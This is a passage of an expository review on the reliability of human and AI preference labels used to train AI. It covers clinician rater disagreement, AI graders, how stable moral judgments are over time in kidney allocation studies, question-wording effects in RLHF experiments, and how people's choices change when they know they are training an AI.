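HealthBench offers some evidence that missing information causes raters to disagree. The odds that raters disagreed were about 2.5 times as high when the conversation lacked context or was ambiguous as when nothing was uncertain. The odds didn't rise when medicine had no clear answer. Borgohain and Mariathas suggest giving raters fuller cases, which is easy and worth trying. However, missing information explained only about 3% of the variation in disagreement.

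Criteria can at least reward a model for asking for information. *InclusionMed* (2026) tested current models on HealthBench Professional, a harder successor to HealthBench. Of eight kinds of criteria, those about gathering and clarifying information had the lowest pass rate, with a median of 66% across ten leading models.

Raters also don't see the outcome. Another psychiatrist in Jafari and colleagues' study pointed out that a reply telling someone they are doing fine may comfort them today and delay treatment for years. The rater will never learn whether treatment was delayed, so they can't improve with experience the way a clinician who follows patients can.

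Raters aren't responsible for the patient, which could make their labels too cautious or not cautious enough. A rater can recommend the emergency department without facing any consequences, whereas a clinician has to consider a crowded ward and a patient who may stop confiding in them. A rater may also accept a relaxed reply that the same clinician would be afraid to give in person. High agreement between raters doesn't rule out either problem, because they all rate under the same conditions.

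### AI in place of the expert

In PsyCoPref, GPT-4o supplied all the labels and the therapists only checked them. One therapist agreed with GPT-4o's labels on 184 of the 200 pairs and the other on 170, an average of 88.5%. This is good evidence that GPT-4o can recognise a clearly better counselling reply.

The later steps also relied on GPT-4o. A reward model trained on PsyCoPref matched GPT-4o's labels on 98% of test pairs, a higher rate than either therapist's, though each pair consisted of a message's highest- and lowest-scoring replies. Zhang and colleagues then trained a counselling model and had GPT-4o compare its replies with GPT-4o's own. The new model won 87% of the time, or 77% when the replies had to be of similar length. If GPT-4o's ratings favour qualities that therapists don't value, this procedure would train the new model to show those qualities and then score it higher for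 them.

AI can also write the criteria. Shah, Hines and colleagues (2026) tested this in *Case-Specific Rubrics for Clinical AI Evaluation*, using software that drafts notes of medical appointments. For each case, a clinician picked the best and worst of three to five notes and then wrote weighted criteria. An AI grader scored both notes three times, and the criteria passed only if the best note's lowest score was higher than the worst note's highest. Of 5,797 sets of criteria, 3,060 passed. The rest failed either because they left out something that had influenced the clinician's choice or because the grader misapplied them.

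The team then ranked ten notes per case by two clinicians' criteria and by an AI model's. For later versions of the software, the two clinicians' rankings had a correlation of 0.38 to 0.43, so they put roughly 70% of pairs of notes in the same order. The AI's rankings agreed with the clinicians' slightly better than they agreed with each other, at 0.42 to 0.46, partly because the notes had become so good that clinicians had little left to distinguish. Using the AI cost about a thousandth as much.

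AI-written criteria still leave a lot out. *RubricBench* (2026) reports that the best method it tested recovered only 53.8% of the criteria that people had written, and *RubricRAG* (2026) found that AI-written criteria for HealthBench lacked clinical detail. Gunjal and colleagues found that training on AI-written criteria produced a HealthBench score of 32.0%, which rose to 35.9% when the AI wrote the criteria from a reference answer. That was about the same as the score with physicians' criteria. An expert's time may therefore be better spent writing a good answer than writing criteria for one.

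Researchers usually check an AI grader by comparing its agreement with experts to the experts' agreement with one another. *A rubric-based controlled comparison of frontier language models* (2026) reports that the panel of AI graders used in MedHELM, a set of medical tests, had an intraclass correlation of 0.47 with clinicians, against 0.43 between clinicians. Matching such low agreement is weak evidence that an AI grader is reliable. Agreement is far higher on narrow questions. *Are LLMs Ready to Assist Physicians?* (2026) reports that a grader and trained annotators gave the same verdict on 95% of 3,864 criteria, all for one model's replies.

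Which cases the grader gets wrong matters more than its overall agreement with clinicians. Bentley and colleagues' main AI grader agreed with the clinicians' majority view (alpha 0.81) more than the clinicians agreed with one another (0.77), partly because a majority vote removes individual slips. But the four AI graders they tested matched only 77% to 85% of the majority's ratings in the most harmful category. A chatbot trained on such a grader's scores could learn to give the harmful replies that the grader misses.

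### What companies disclose

OpenAI has published more about its work with clinicians than about the resulting labels. Its 2025 announcement gives the number of clinicians, their tasks and rate of agreement, but omits how many labels went into training, what instructions the clinicians followed and what happened when they disagreed. According to The Decoder's *OpenAI says its new ChatGPT for Clinicians outperforms doctors on clinical tasks*, physicians had reviewed more than 700,000 model responses by the product's launch in 2026, but a review can be anything from a safety check to a training label.

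The benchmarks are more open. OpenAI released the data for HealthBench Professional, on which ChatGPT for Clinicians scored 59.0 and physicians with unlimited time and web access scored 43.7. The Decoder points out that OpenAI designed this test and ran its own models on it. Outsiders can at least inspect the criteria and repeat the scoring, which they can't do for most medical benchmarks. *InclusionMed* found enough public material to reproduce only 104 of 388 benchmarks.

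No comparable check is possible for private training labels. Jafari and colleagues note that most of the major papers on reinforcement learning from human feedback don't report how much annotators agreed. If a commercial chatbot reminds every distressed user that it is an AI, outsiders can't tell whether most of the company's clinicians wanted that or whether the company followed a single clinician like Expert C.

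## Asking the same person the same question again

To find out whether someone would give the same answer next week, researchers have to put the same case to that person again. Comparing people with one another can't show this, because two psychiatrists may both be guessing when they agree about a reply, or may each hold a firm view when they disagree.

### Six kidney pairs over two weeks

*On The Stability of Moral Preferences* (Boerstler, Keswani and colleagues, 2024) reports two studies that repeated questions about kidney allocation. Participants chose between pairs of invented patients in up to ten sessions over two weeks, and saw six of the pairs repeatedly. Both studies had few participants.

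In the second study, people gave their usual answer more than 99% of the time on easy pairs and 86–88% of the time on contested ones. At that rate, two labels from the same person on different days will disagree on about one in five contested pairs. People also differed widely in how often they changed their answers.

The result on easy pairs makes carelessness an unlikely explanation. Someone who clicked at random on a quarter of all questions would depart from their usual answer about 13% of the time on easy and contested pairs alike. Haste doesn't explain the changed answers either, since people tended to be less consistent on the pairs they took longer over. They were least consistent when they found the choice difficult.

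Boerstler and colleagues also fitted a separate model to each session and checked how often two models chose the same patient across all possible pairs. Models fitted to different sessions of the same person agreed on about 80% of pairs, compared with 73% for models of different people. Even for a simulated participant who always followed the same rule, agreement reached only 89%, because one session contains too few questions to identify the rule precisely. Limited data can therefore account for about 11 of the 20 points of disagreement within a person. The other 9 points could mean that people's priorities shift between sessions, but a person with fixed priorities who answers inconsistently when the choice is close would also score below 89%.

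Some participants dropped out. Those who kept answering questions about kidneys for two weeks were probably more conscientious than average, so members of the general public may change their answers more often than these participants did.

### A larger kidney study

Keswani, Cousins and colleagues (2025), in *Moral Change or Noise?*, ran a similar study with many more people. Each session had 60 pairs of patients described by eight features, including past violent crimes and drinking habits. Six pairs appeared twice in every session, with the sides and the order of the features shuffled so that participants wouldn't recognise the repeats. Sessions were about two days apart. Of 1,410 participants, 404 gave valid answers in at least three sessions, and only 132 did so in all five.

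People gave an answer other than their usual one between 6% and 20% of the time, depending on the pair of patients. They were most consistent when seven features favoured one patient and only one favoured the other. They were less consistent when, for example, the first patient had waited seven years and was of normal weight, while the second had waited three years, was underweight, had two dependents and was less likely to reject the kidney.

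Over six showings of a pair, 80% stability is less than halfway from coin-tossing to perfect consistency. Someone who tossed a coin each time would match their own more frequent choice 66% of the time on average, because the researcher identifies that choice only after seeing all six answers.

As in the earlier study, answers were less stable when the choice was close or the person answered slowly, and also when the person used more features. Keswani and colleagues split the participants at the median on the stability of their answers, and again on the agreement between the models fitted to their different sessions. The 147 people who were stable on both measures relied on few features and gave increasing weight to the most important one over the sessions. The 153 who were unstable on both used many features throughout, and their fitted weights changed a great deal.

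Those shifts in the weights are weak evidence that people's values changed. With only 60 answers to estimate eight weights, wavering alone would make the estimates vary. The measure also adds up the changes from each session to the next, so it can only rise. Testing how well a model trained on one session predicted later answers gives better evidence. For the group that was unstable on both measures, predictions grew worse with time in three of four comparisons. Random slips alone would make a model equally wrong about tomorrow's answers and next week's, so some people probably changed their priorities, though accuracy fell by only a few percentage points.

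Models fitted to individuals made wrong predictions 16 percentage points more often for this group than for the group that was stable on both. A better model could remove only part of that difference, because no model can reliably predict answers that vary at random.

### Moral dilemmas a week apart

The same pattern appears outside decisions about kidney patients. In *How Stable are Moral Judgments?*, Rehren and Sinnott-Armstrong (2022) had participants judge the same acts three times, six to eight days apart. The acts came from sacrificial dilemmas, in which someone can save several people by harming one.

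*How Stable are Moral Judgments?* reports that 49% of ratings on a seven-point scale changed between the first two rounds, with an average correlation of 0.66 between the two sets. About 14% crossed the midpoint, meaning the person now leaned the other way. These reversals averaged 3.6 points, which is too large to dismiss as people wavering near the middle of the scale.

Ratings of sacrificial dilemmas were about as stable as answers to other moral questionnaires, which suggests that unusual difficulty doesn't explain why the ratings changed. *How Stable Are Moral Judgments* (2022), the researchers' summary of the work, reports no evidence for any of the three explanations they tested. These findings are consistent with the kidney results, which compare easy and hard cases of one kind, whereas the dilemma study compares different kinds of moral question. Rehren's thesis, *On the Stability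 of Moral Judgment Over Time* (2020), found that the changes were hard to explain as people changing their minds for reasons.

Researchers in health choice experiments sometimes repeat a question within a single sitting, as in some of the maternal care surveys. This is a much weaker test because a participant may remember the first answer and repeat it. A high pass rate shows that people were paying attention, but it is only weak evidence that they would choose the same clinic a week later.

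### Answers with no preference behind them

One reason answers change, according to Ghafouri and colleagues, is that people often answer questions on which they have no view. In 1964 the political scientist Philip Converse reported that people who were asked the same political questions months apart gave close to random answers on several issues. Researchers call such answers non-attitudes. People give them to be cooperative or to avoid looking ignorant.

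Other answers fall between a non-attitude and a settled view. A person forms a constructed preference on the spot from whatever stands out in the question. It partly reflects what the person cares about, but it may change when the question is reworded. A measurement artefact comes from a failure of the task, such as a rater misreading the scale. Genuine preferences tend to stay the same over time and across rewordings, fit with the person's related views and predict what the person does, though some are not yet settled.

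To see how often each kind occurs, Ghafouri and colleagues searched for repeats in PRISM, the dataset of people's conversations with chatbots. A program converted the text into numbers and measured how similar two items were, with 1 meaning identical. The team kept pairs from the same rater with a similarity of at least 0.90 and called a pair inconsistent if the scores differed by 15 points or more out of 100. This gave 136 inconsistent pairs out of 683, or 19.9%. In 44 of the 136, the message, the reply and the model were all identical, and the team sorted these by hand:

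| Category | Example of one rater's scores | Cases |
|---|---|---|
| Non-attitude | A standard reply to "Hello": 10, 50 and 100 | 25 |
| Constructed preference | A neutral reply about whether Kanye West is a good role model: 87 and 54 | 14 |
| Measurement artefact | A reply that only repeated the user's question: 47 and 1 | 4 |
| Genuine but unsettled | A reply agreeing with a political statement: 63 and 85 | 1 |

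These 44 cases cannot show how often people contradict themselves, because Ghafouri and colleagues selected them for having different scores. They also don't reliably show what share of inconsistent answers are non-attitudes. The researchers put all 18 exchanges of greetings, thanks and the like in that category because they could not think of a preference anyone might have about them. But a rater might dislike canned greetings, or might have moved the slider by accident. The researchers acknowledge that their sorting is a matter of interpretation.

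Some of the repeats may come from the same occasion. Kirk and colleagues explain that, after the opening message, PRISM participants scored two replies from the same model at each turn. A model sometimes produces the same words twice. One of the 44 cases is a reply to a thank-you message that mentions tips on investing money, and it is unlikely to have come up word for word in two separate conversations. If the rater saw both copies together, scoring them 100 and 50 suggests inattention or confusion about the task rather than a change of opinion over time.

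The overall rate is also uncertain. In a robustness check at the same similarity threshold, Ghafouri and colleagues count 43,933 similar pairs instead of 683, and find 54.9% of them inconsistent. The larger count may include pairs of different replies to the same message. PRISM has up to four replies to each of its 8,011 opening messages, which makes up to 48,066 such pairs. Scoring two different replies differently only shows a preference for one of them. The claim that the typical PRISM rater was inconsistent on 56.4% of similar pairs may have the same flaw, so 19.9% is the safer figure.

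### Near-repeats in ratings of harm

The other dataset, *PluriHarms* (Li, Mire and colleagues, 2026), contains no exact repeats. In it, 100 people rated the same 150 requests to an AI for harmfulness, from 0 for a question about the weather to 100 for one about trafficking children. Ghafouri and colleagues lowered the similarity threshold to 0.70 and found seven pairs of similar requests. A person's two ratings differed by at least 15 points in 240 of 673 comparisons (35.7%).

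That figure overstates the problem, because Ghafouri and colleagues judged that four of the seven pairs should get different ratings. For example, one pair combines a question about how a school records grades with one about what personal details the school holds on its pupils. In about 106 of the 240 supposed inconsistencies, the rater scored the worse request higher, as the researchers thought they should.

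The three pairs that the team considered equivalent give a fairer test. In 16.7% of comparisons for these pairs, the two scores differed by more than 30 points. One rater gave scores of 100 and 0 to two requests for ways to override a nuclear reactor's safety systems, which is hard to defend. But raters as a group also scored one of these requests 15 points higher than the other, so they may have seen a real difference.

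### Do inconsistent raters see less harm?

Ghafouri and colleagues also report that less consistent raters judged requests to be less harmful. If so, inconsistency would bias the labels as well as adding noise. Since they had no repeats, they measured each rater's consistency within themes such as self-harm or privacy:

$$\text{inconsistency ratio} = \frac{\text{variance of the rater's scores within a theme}}{\text{average variance of random sets of the same rater's scores}}$$

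Raters count as consistent when their ratio is well below 1. The half with the lower ratios gave scores 13.2 points higher on average than the other half.

The requests within a theme differ by design. Li and colleagues built the dataset to range from harmless to clearly harmful, with an AI writing 11 versions of each original request at increasing levels of harm. Suppose one rater gives five requests about self-harm a score of 95 each, while another scores them 20, 40, 60, 80 and 100 to match their severity. The first rater has a ratio of 0. The second rater has a ratio of about 1 if their other scores vary as widely, even though they might repeat every score exactly next week. The result may therefore mean only that people who draw finer distinctions find less harm on average.

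The team simulated small labelling projects by repeatedly drawing five raters for each request and labelling it harmful if most of the five scored it above 50. Compared with drawing from everyone, drawing only from the more consistent half of raters changed 17 of the 150 labels (11.3%), and drawing only from the less consistent half changed 11. The study reports that filtering out inconsistent raters changed 18.6% of the majority labels, but that figure seems to be the sum of the two results, 28 out of 150.

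Chance could account for some of those changes too. Li and colleagues deliberately chose many borderline requests. If 55% of all raters consider a request harmful, a majority of five randomly chosen raters will say the opposite 41% of the time. A fair test would compare the filter's effect with the effect of dropping half the raters at random.

Ghafouri and colleagues consider the objection that raters are simply inattentive. They reply that inconsistencies persist among people who pass attention checks, and the near-perfect stability on easy kidney pairs supports this reply. Another objection is that errors average out over many labels, or that a reward model with a parameter for each rater can account for them. They reply that inconsistent raters lean towards leniency, which symmetric noise would not produce, but this reply is weaker because it relies on the inconsistency ratio. They also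 accept that nobody yet knows how common the problem is in the data companies use, or whether filtering improves a reward model.

### Ties, slips and changes of mind

How a developer should handle a changed answer depends on why the person changed it. On contested kidney pairs, the person most likely changed it because they see the two patients as nearly equal, which the Bradley–Terry model can represent as a small gap between the patients' scores.

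The developer should keep both answers in this case. Suppose instead that everyone picks patient A six times in ten, and that the developer asks everyone twice and discards the people who switch. About 0.6² = 36% of participants pick A both times and 0.4² = 16% pick B both times, so A's share of the remaining answers rises from 60% to 69%. The fitted gap doubles from 0.41 to 0.81, which makes a close call look like a clear preference. It would be better to let participants say that a pair is too close to call, and have the policy settle near-ties by lottery or another rule that the hospital can defend.

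A slip occurs when a person means to choose A but clicks B. If people slip 15% of the time, asking three times and taking the majority answer cuts the error rate to about 6%, provided the slips are independent, but it triples the cost. When slips are equally likely in both directions, they mostly shrink the gaps between scores, so a developer who wants to estimate priorities may do better to spend the money on new pairs.

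The order of a person's answers can help distinguish a change of mind from random wavering. Suppose a person sees the same pair of patients ten times and chooses A five times and B five times. If they are wavering at random, all 252 possible orders of those answers are equally likely, and only 2 of them contain a single switch between patients. Five As followed by five Bs is therefore good evidence that something changed.

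Repeating a question doesn't reveal why a person's answers changed. Keswani and colleagues point out that people who came to rely more on one feature may have worked out what mattered most to them, or may have grown tired and taken a shortcut. The developer should give more weight to their later answers if they were learning, but the earlier answers are better if they were tired. Methods exist for favouring recent labels and for tolerating random errors, but a developer has to know which problem is present to pick the right one, and people's answers alone don't show that.

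The obvious remedy is to show people their conflicting answers and ask which one they stand by, and why. Their reasons may be rationalisations, as the research on self-insight suggests. But for a policy that allocates kidneys, an answer they confirm after seeing the conflict is probably a better label than either original answer. If the person has no view, the developer should record that and leave the answer out of training.

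### Filtering and down-weighting raters

Most developers won't investigate every changed answer. Ghafouri and colleagues suggest a cheaper approach, which is to estimate each rater's reliability from repeated items and either drop unreliable raters or count their labels for less:

$$\mathcal{L} = \sum_a w_a \mathcal{L}_a$$

Here $\mathcal{L}_a$ is the total training penalty from rater $a$'s labels, and $w_a$ is that rater's reliability. A label from a rater with reliability 0.9 counts 1.5 times as much as one from a rater with reliability 0.6.

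One recommendation for routine work is to repeat 5–8% of each rater's items, with at least 20 other items in between and at least 15–20 repeats per rater. At 5%, this adds $250 to a $5,000 project. This many repeats is enough to catch people who click at random, but too few to rank ordinary raters. A rater whose true rate of self-agreement is 80% has about a one-in-five chance of scoring 70% or lower on 20 repeats, and about the same chance of scoring 90% or higher.

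For high-stakes uses, Ghafouri and colleagues recommend asking the same raters to redo 20–30% of the items after one or two weeks, rewording some items, and interviewing 10–20 raters about how they make their judgements. This raises the cost of labelling by at least half, which seems reasonable for a system that will help allocate organs.

Filtering out inconsistent participants can also change whose views a policy learns. Ghafouri and colleagues found that demographic and psychological traits barely predicted their inconsistency ratio, so a filter based on it might not exclude any particular social group. But it could still favour people who decide by simple rules. In the larger kidney study, the most consistent participants used the fewest features. Someone who always chooses the patient with more dependents will give the same answer every time, whereas someone who weighs all eight features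 will sometimes find the patients nearly equal and may change their answer.

Screening raters on easy pairs is safer. People in the smaller kidney study gave their usual answer on these pairs more than 99% of the time, so a participant who keeps changing answers on them probably isn't reading the cases. A participant who changes answers only on contested pairs may be reading more carefully than everyone else.

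## How wording, format and purpose change the answers

Someone who gives the same answer every week may still answer differently when a researcher asks about the same case in another way. To measure this, researchers randomly assign people to different versions of a survey about the same cases and compare the groups' answers.

### Fitting people to the algorithm

Algorithms that learn from comparisons of clips usually assume that people judge by partial return (the points earned within the clip) or regret (how far the driving fell short of the best available). In *Influencing Humans to Conform to Preference Models for RLHF*, Hatgis-Kessell, Knox and colleagues (2025) tried to get people to judge the way the algorithms assume, instead of looking for a more accurate assumption.

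Their participants compared pairs of clips, most of them three moves long, of a van driving around a small grid. Each move lost one point on ordinary road and two on brick. A coin added one point, a roadblock took away one, reaching the destination added 50 and hitting a sheep took away 50. Participants learned these values by driving the van themselves before they compared clips. Because the researchers set the points, they knew how someone who followed either rule perfectly would answer, and they could check whether a reward learned from the labels led to good driving.

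They tried three interventions:

- Display: people saw each clip's score or its regret beside the clip, with no instruction to use the number.
- Training: people learned to calculate one of the two quantities, practised judging clips by it with feedback, and learned which other ways of judging to avoid.
- Rewording: instead of "Which path do you prefer?", people read "Which path has better immediate outcomes?" (for partial return) or "Which path reflects better decision-making?" (for regret).

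In the earlier ambulance example, someone asked to judge immediate outcomes would have no basis for choosing between the clips, but someone asked to judge decision-making would pick the ambulance heading for the hospital.

In one of two follow-ups, people trained on the van game then judged a spaceship game with different points. In the other, the researchers reworded the question in a van game with tunnels that led to random exits. The randomness makes regret differ from a third quantity, the change in expected return, which also rises when a van gets a lucky exit.

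| Intervention | Target rule | People per group | Answers matching the rule, without and with the intervention | Learned reward |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Display | Partial return | 39–42 | 49% → 75% | Better |
| Display | Regret | 42–43 | 56% → 76% | Better |
| Training | Partial return | 10 | 54% → 76% | Worse |
| Training | Regret | 10 | 69% → 75% | Better |
| Training, then a new game | Partial return | 10 | 60% → 86% | Better |
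| Training, then a new game | Regret | 10 | 73% → 73% | Better |
| Rewording | Partial return | 9 | 55% → 65% | Better |
| Rewording | Regret | 9 | 70% → 69% | Better |
| Rewording, with tunnels | Change in expected return | 10 | 68% → 69% | Better |
| Rewording, with tunnels | Regret | 10 | 66% → 61% | Mixed |

The last column shows whether the labels led to near-optimal driving more often than the control group's labels did. The researchers judged this from graphs, without a significance test.

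Display worked well, but it is only a proof of concept, since a developer who already knew the points wouldn't need to learn them from people. Training is more practical, and in the van game it moved answers towards whichever rule people were trained in. In the spaceship game, only the people trained in partial return followed their rule more than the control group did. Those trained in regret found it harder to concentrate and rated themselves worse at working out the quantity, so Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues suspect fatigue. The control group's answers also already fitted regret fairly well, which left less room for improvement.

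Rewording a question takes almost no effort, but only the question about immediate outcomes clearly worked as intended. In the tunnel game, "Which path do you prefer to start with?" was meant to shift answers towards change in expected return but significantly shifted them towards regret. The researchers had picked the wordings for the original van game by voting among themselves. A developer would do better to test several wordings on participants first.

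These are small experiments. Outside the display study, each group had nine or ten people giving 50 answers each, and the significance tests treated the answers as independent. Each person supplied about a tenth of a group's data, so one unusual person could skew the group's result. The researchers also replaced anyone who failed a comprehension test or preferred a clip that ended with the sheep. In the training experiment they removed 9 of 19 people from the control group but only 1 of 11 from the regret group, so the remaining groups may have differed in more than their training.

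### When matching the rule doesn't help

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues conclude that every training intervention improved the learned reward, but their summary of results includes one that made it worse. People trained to judge by partial return followed that rule far more closely than the control group did, yet the algorithm that assumed partial return learned worse driving from their labels than from the control group's.

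The likely cause is the weakness of partial return described earlier: labels can't reveal a constant added to every step's reward unless some clips end early, and few of these clips did. When the researchers added 50 artificial labels for pairs in which one clip reached the destination early, the results improved. The same algorithm often learned good driving from people trained in regret, even though it assumed they were using partial return. A developer therefore can't assume that labels are good just because they match the algorithm's model of people.

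### Repairing the measurement or replacing the preference

Training people to answer by a rule could stop the algorithm from misinterpreting their answers, or it could replace their view with the developer's. The van experiment can't show which of these happens because participants had learned what every outcome was worth, so they had no values of their own for the training to replace.

Even so, the trained groups' answers may not reflect their preferences. After they had finished, the researchers asked how often they agreed with the rule, on a scale from 1 (always disagreed) to 7 (always agreed). The average was 6.3 for regret but 4.2 for partial return. The researchers had also changed the question to ask which path had "the highest score so far" or the highest "biggest possible final score". Someone can calculate that correctly and still think the other path is better.

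When preference data is used to train a high-stakes policy, it matters whether the instructions let people apply their own values. Suppose clinicians are comparing recordings of medics at work. If they are told to "Judge the decision, not whether the casualty lived", they know what to evaluate and can still use their own values. If they are told to "Prefer the casualty with more expected years of life", the instruction supplies the value, so the labels mostly measure how well they follow it. Telling them to "Consider only the first hour" prevents them from giving weight to a disability that appears later, although it looks like a neutral instruction about scope.

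A developer could test whether training clinicians improves their preference labels by training half of them, fitting a policy to each half's labels, and asking a new, untrained group which policy it would accept. If the group prefers the policy learned from the trained clinicians, the training probably made the labels a more accurate measure of preferences. If the group rejects that policy, the trained clinicians may have learned a rule that few others share.

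Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues also suggest collecting answers to both kinds of question. For example, winning a lottery has a higher partial return than losing it, but buying the ticket was still a mistake when judged by regret. A system that learns both facts, as answers to separate questions, has more information than one that learns only one of them.

### Letting people choose equal treatment

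The answer options can matter more than the wording of the question. When forced to choose, visitors to the Moral Machine website on average spared women over men, the fit over the unfit, and high-status people over low-status people. In *Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, Bigman and Gray (2020) argued that these results don't show that people want cars to discriminate, because the website gave visitors no way to ask for equal treatment.

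Researchers randomly assigned 2,352 adults in the United States and the United Kingdom to one of two surveys. Both asked how designers should program self-driving cars, one feature at a time. In the forced version, for example, people chose whether the car should kill men to save women or kill women to save men. The other version also let them choose to treat men's and women's lives equally.

When forced to choose between saving men and saving women, 87.7% chose women. When equal treatment was also an option, 97.9% chose it. If people who favour equal treatment chose at random when forced, only about half of the forced group would have saved women, so most must have preferred saving women to saving men. The two results are consistent, since someone can rank equal treatment first, saving women second and saving men last. But a forced choice records only the order of the last two. The Bradley–Terry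 formula would turn the 87.7% into a score gap of 1.96 in favour of women, and a car trained on that gap would favour women even though almost everyone chose equal treatment when it was offered.

Bigman and Gray ask what would have happened if the Moral Machine had made people choose between black and white victims. The totals might have revealed a racial bias, but that wouldn't mean people want to share the road with cars that discriminate by race.

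*Reply to: Life and death decisions of autonomous vehicles*, by Awad, Dsouza and colleagues, made two objections. Each Moral Machine dilemma varied at least two features, so people who thought age shouldn't count could have ignored it and chosen by another feature. Had millions done so, the results would have shown age to be unimportant. This is a fair point about the Moral Machine, though ignoring a feature was a way of voting against counting it, and that is a lot to expect visitors to work out for themselves. In Bigman and Gray's forced version, gender was the only difference between the victims, so people who wanted to ignore it could only choose at random.

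The other objection is that the word "kill" appeared in both unequal options but not in the equal one, which made equality sound painless. The same policy could be described as killing children and elderly people indiscriminately. Bigman and Gray had anticipated this and run a second survey of 843 Americans, in which the equal option was for the car to decide whom to save and whom to kill without considering the feature. Large majorities still chose it for gender (92.6%), fitness (88.8%) and status (84.7%), but 53.1% now wanted cars to spare people who obeyed the law over people who broke it. Awad and colleagues calculate that support for equal treatment fell by 16 to 27 percentage points on half the questions.

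Wording may not explain the whole fall. The first survey used samples chosen to resemble the US and UK populations, while the second used people who signed up on Amazon Mechanical Turk. Assigning the two wordings at random within one sample would have separated the effect of wording from the effect of the sample.

Awad and colleagues also had unpublished data from Moral Machine visitors, who could set a slider for each feature after 13 dilemmas, with equal treatment at the midpoint. Of these visitors, 585,531 moved at least one slider. Most wanted to save humans over animals, more lives over fewer, the young over the old, and people crossing legally over people crossing illegally. For gender and fitness, the most common setting was equality. The slider and dilemma answers clearly conflicted only on status, where the same visitors had favoured high-status people in the dilemmas but chose equal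 treatment on the slider.

However, each slider started at an estimate of the visitor's preference, calculated from the 13 choices they had just made. People often adjust too little from a suggested value, so this probably pulled the settings towards the original results. The pattern was similar among people who had moved the slider in question, but they had also seen the suggested value.

Data from both critics and defenders of the Moral Machine suggest that people prefer equal treatment regardless of gender, fitness and status. A developer who trained a car to use those features would be relying on forced choices that people reject when given an alternative. Age remains in dispute. About 80% of Bigman and Gray's first sample wanted cars to treat children and elderly people equally, but the slider responses clearly favoured the young. The disagreement could come from the wording, the sliders'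 starting positions or the samples, or from a real difference between how people think about a general rule and how they react to a particular child.

In a third survey, 89.9% of 993 Americans preferred a car that considered only features of the situation, such as the number of lives, to one that also considered personal features. This is limited evidence about age, because the rejected car used age, gender and status together. Someone who wanted cars to spare children would also have had to accept discrimination by gender and status.

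### Knowing that the answers will train an AI

People may also answer differently once they know what their answers are for. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2023), in *Humans Forgo Reward to Instill Fairness into AI*, tested this with the ultimatum game, in which a proposer suggests how to split $10 and a responder accepts or rejects the offer. If the responder rejects it, neither player gets anything. People often reject small offers, although a responder who cared only about money would accept every offer.

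Participants played 24 rounds as the responder, half with an AI proposer and half with a human one, and received offers of $1 to $6. The researchers told one group that its choices would train an AI they would face in a later session, and a webcam symbol reminded them of this in every round. The control group was not told about any training.

The 110 people who thought they were training an AI rejected more offers of $3 or less than the 103 people in the control group. The difference was modest, roughly 0.4 standard deviations as estimated from the reported test statistics. The trainees may have rejected low offers to get better ones for themselves later, so a second experiment added a group whose AI would face only other people. Both training groups rejected more low offers than the control group, by roughly 0.6 to 0.7 standard deviations, and didn't differ detectably from each other. Both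 also accepted slightly fewer fair offers, mainly those of $4.

The sacrifice was small. The computer drew one round at random and paid participants 5% of what they had earned in it, so rejecting $3 cost 15 cents, and only if that round was drawn. The experiment shows that people will pay a little to teach an AI fairness, but not that they would give up anything substantial.

Treiman, Ho and Kool (2024), in *The consequences of AI training on human decision-making*, report five experiments with the same basic result. When participants returned for a session that would not train an AI, those who had earlier trained one still rejected more unfair offers, as if they had formed a habit. Treiman, Ho and Kool (2025), in *Do People Think Fast or Slow When Training AI?*, interpret the behaviour as intuitive rather than calculated. According to WashU's *Humans change their own behavior when training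 AI*, the team didn't ask participants about their motives in the 2024 experiments, so the reasons remain uncertain.

Whether this shift makes the labels invalid depends on what the developer wants to know. Suppose a responder who would normally accept $2 rejects it to discourage the AI from making such low offers. A model trained on that rejection to predict which offers people accept will be wrong about this person. But if the goal is an AI that makes offers people consider fair, the rejection may be the more useful answer. Treiman and colleagues treat the shift as a source of bias. That is right for systems meant to imitate ordinary behaviour, but less clearly so for systems meant to follow people's considered wishes.

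The habit could also make labels harder to validate. A hospital might have doctors label cases for a triage program and then compare the labels with how the same doctors treat patients. If labelling has changed how the doctors practise, their treatment decisions will match the labels more closely than they would have before. The hospital can avoid this by recording the doctors' ordinary decisions before the labelling starts.

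Developers who disclose that labels will train an AI can't assume that everyone has that purpose in mind. In *Opting In?*, Treiman, Ho and Kool (2026) let some participants choose whether to contribute to AI training and whether to read an explanation of how the training would use their data. Most agreed to contribute without reading the explanation, and they behaved like people who knew nothing about the training. Those who read it rejected more unfair offers. A longer explanation had little effect on reading time or on how people played.

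Participants chose whether to read, so the readers may already have cared more about fairness. Either way, a dataset gathered under an ordinary consent notice will mix answers from people who are deliberately teaching a system with answers from people who are just responding to the questions. A developer could explain the purpose to every labeller, check that they have understood it, and store the result of that check with their labels.

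The ultimatum game is a poor guide to the size of the effect in organ allocation, because its players give up their own money to influence the AI, while someone choosing between two hypothetical kidney patients gives up nothing. Still, knowing that a program will repeat the choice thousands of times might lead that person to follow a rule that is easy to defend, such as longest wait first, instead of choosing the patient they would have picked in a single case.

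### Whether people want a machine to choose as they would

Some people may not want a program to make the decision. Bigman and Gray cite research, including their own, in which people preferred that machines not make important ethical decisions. A label that records only a choice between two patients doesn't show whether the respondent would rather have a doctor decide than a program.

The experiments above give only indirect evidence on whether people hold machines to different standards. Bigman and Gray's questions were about self-driving cars, so the demand for equal treatment might apply to human drivers too. Participants in Treiman and colleagues' study wanted an AI to make fair offers but never made offers themselves, so they may have wanted the AI to behave just as they would have.

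People may treat a machine differently from another person, which matters if their interactions with an AI become training data. In 2023, Treiman and colleagues found no detectable difference between responses to human and AI proposers. *Adverse reactions to the use of large language models in social interactions*, by contrast, reports that people made choices that reduced payoffs when their partner was an AI, in all five games tested. Treiman and colleagues suggest that they may have found no difference because they showed both kinds of proposer as plain icons, which perhaps made the human ones feel less real.

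A direct test would show everyone the same pair of patients and ask what a doctor should do and what a program should do. Asking each person both questions is cheaper than using separate groups, but the order could affect the answers. The University of Exeter's *Thinking about AI can make people more critical of human decision-makers* describes a survey experiment on hiring with more than 11,000 people in several European countries. People who first thought about decisions by AI became more concerned about discrimination by human recruiters, while those who first thought about human recruiters became less concerned about discrimination by AI.

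### Order, wording and abstention

Researchers usually deal with order effects by randomising the order. In a survey like the Exeter one, this stops one order from determining the overall result, but the average still mixes two different comparisons. It is safer to report the results for each order separately, or to analyse only the question each person answered first.

Hatgis-Kessell and colleagues randomised which clip came first and, before training, added a copy of every label with the two clips swapped. The swapped copies stop a model from learning that the first clip tends to win, but they don't replace randomising because they can't correct labels already distorted by a bias towards one side.

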